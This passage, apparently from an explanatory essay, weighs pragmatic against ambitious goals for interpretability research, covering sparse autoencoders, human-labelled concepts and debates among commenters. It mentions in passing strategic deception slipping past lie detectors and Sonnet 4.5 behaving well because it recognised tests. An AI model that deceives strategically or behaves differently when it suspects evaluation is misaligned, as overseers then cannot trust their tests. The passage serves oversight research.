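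Sparse autoencoders were part of the reason for this change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, a measure that revealed little about their usefulness. It also predicted that classifiers built from sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders a powerful way to find things nobody thought to look for. They may therefore remain useful for finding machine-specific concepts, even if simpler methods are better for familiar ones.

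Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader Neel Nanda in July 2025, summarises the more modest hope as identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other methods. This would help a great deal if the missed concepts were a random sample. But a method that relies on human labels will mostly miss concepts that people have no labels for, and a dangerous plan could depend on one of them.

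A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that researchers who ask in advance how their work will be useful tend to miss the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The pragmatic approach also depends on choosing good tasks. The post warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception.

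*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding trained networks. It compares current practice to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail on a future system.

The post offers some evidence of progress. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Researchers can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this on new models trained to be easier to interpret, so the method may not work on existing ones. According to the post, every current technique also scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that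 researchers can devise.

The choice between these aims depends partly on what overseers want to establish. Researchers needed only one direction in the activations to show that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. But to show that a model contains no dangerous concept that people haven't named, they would have to account for everything in the model that could affect its behaviour.

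A commenter on the ambitious post thinks this is unattainable because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could invalidate it. The commenter still wants the ambitious work to continue, since it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to very different future systems.
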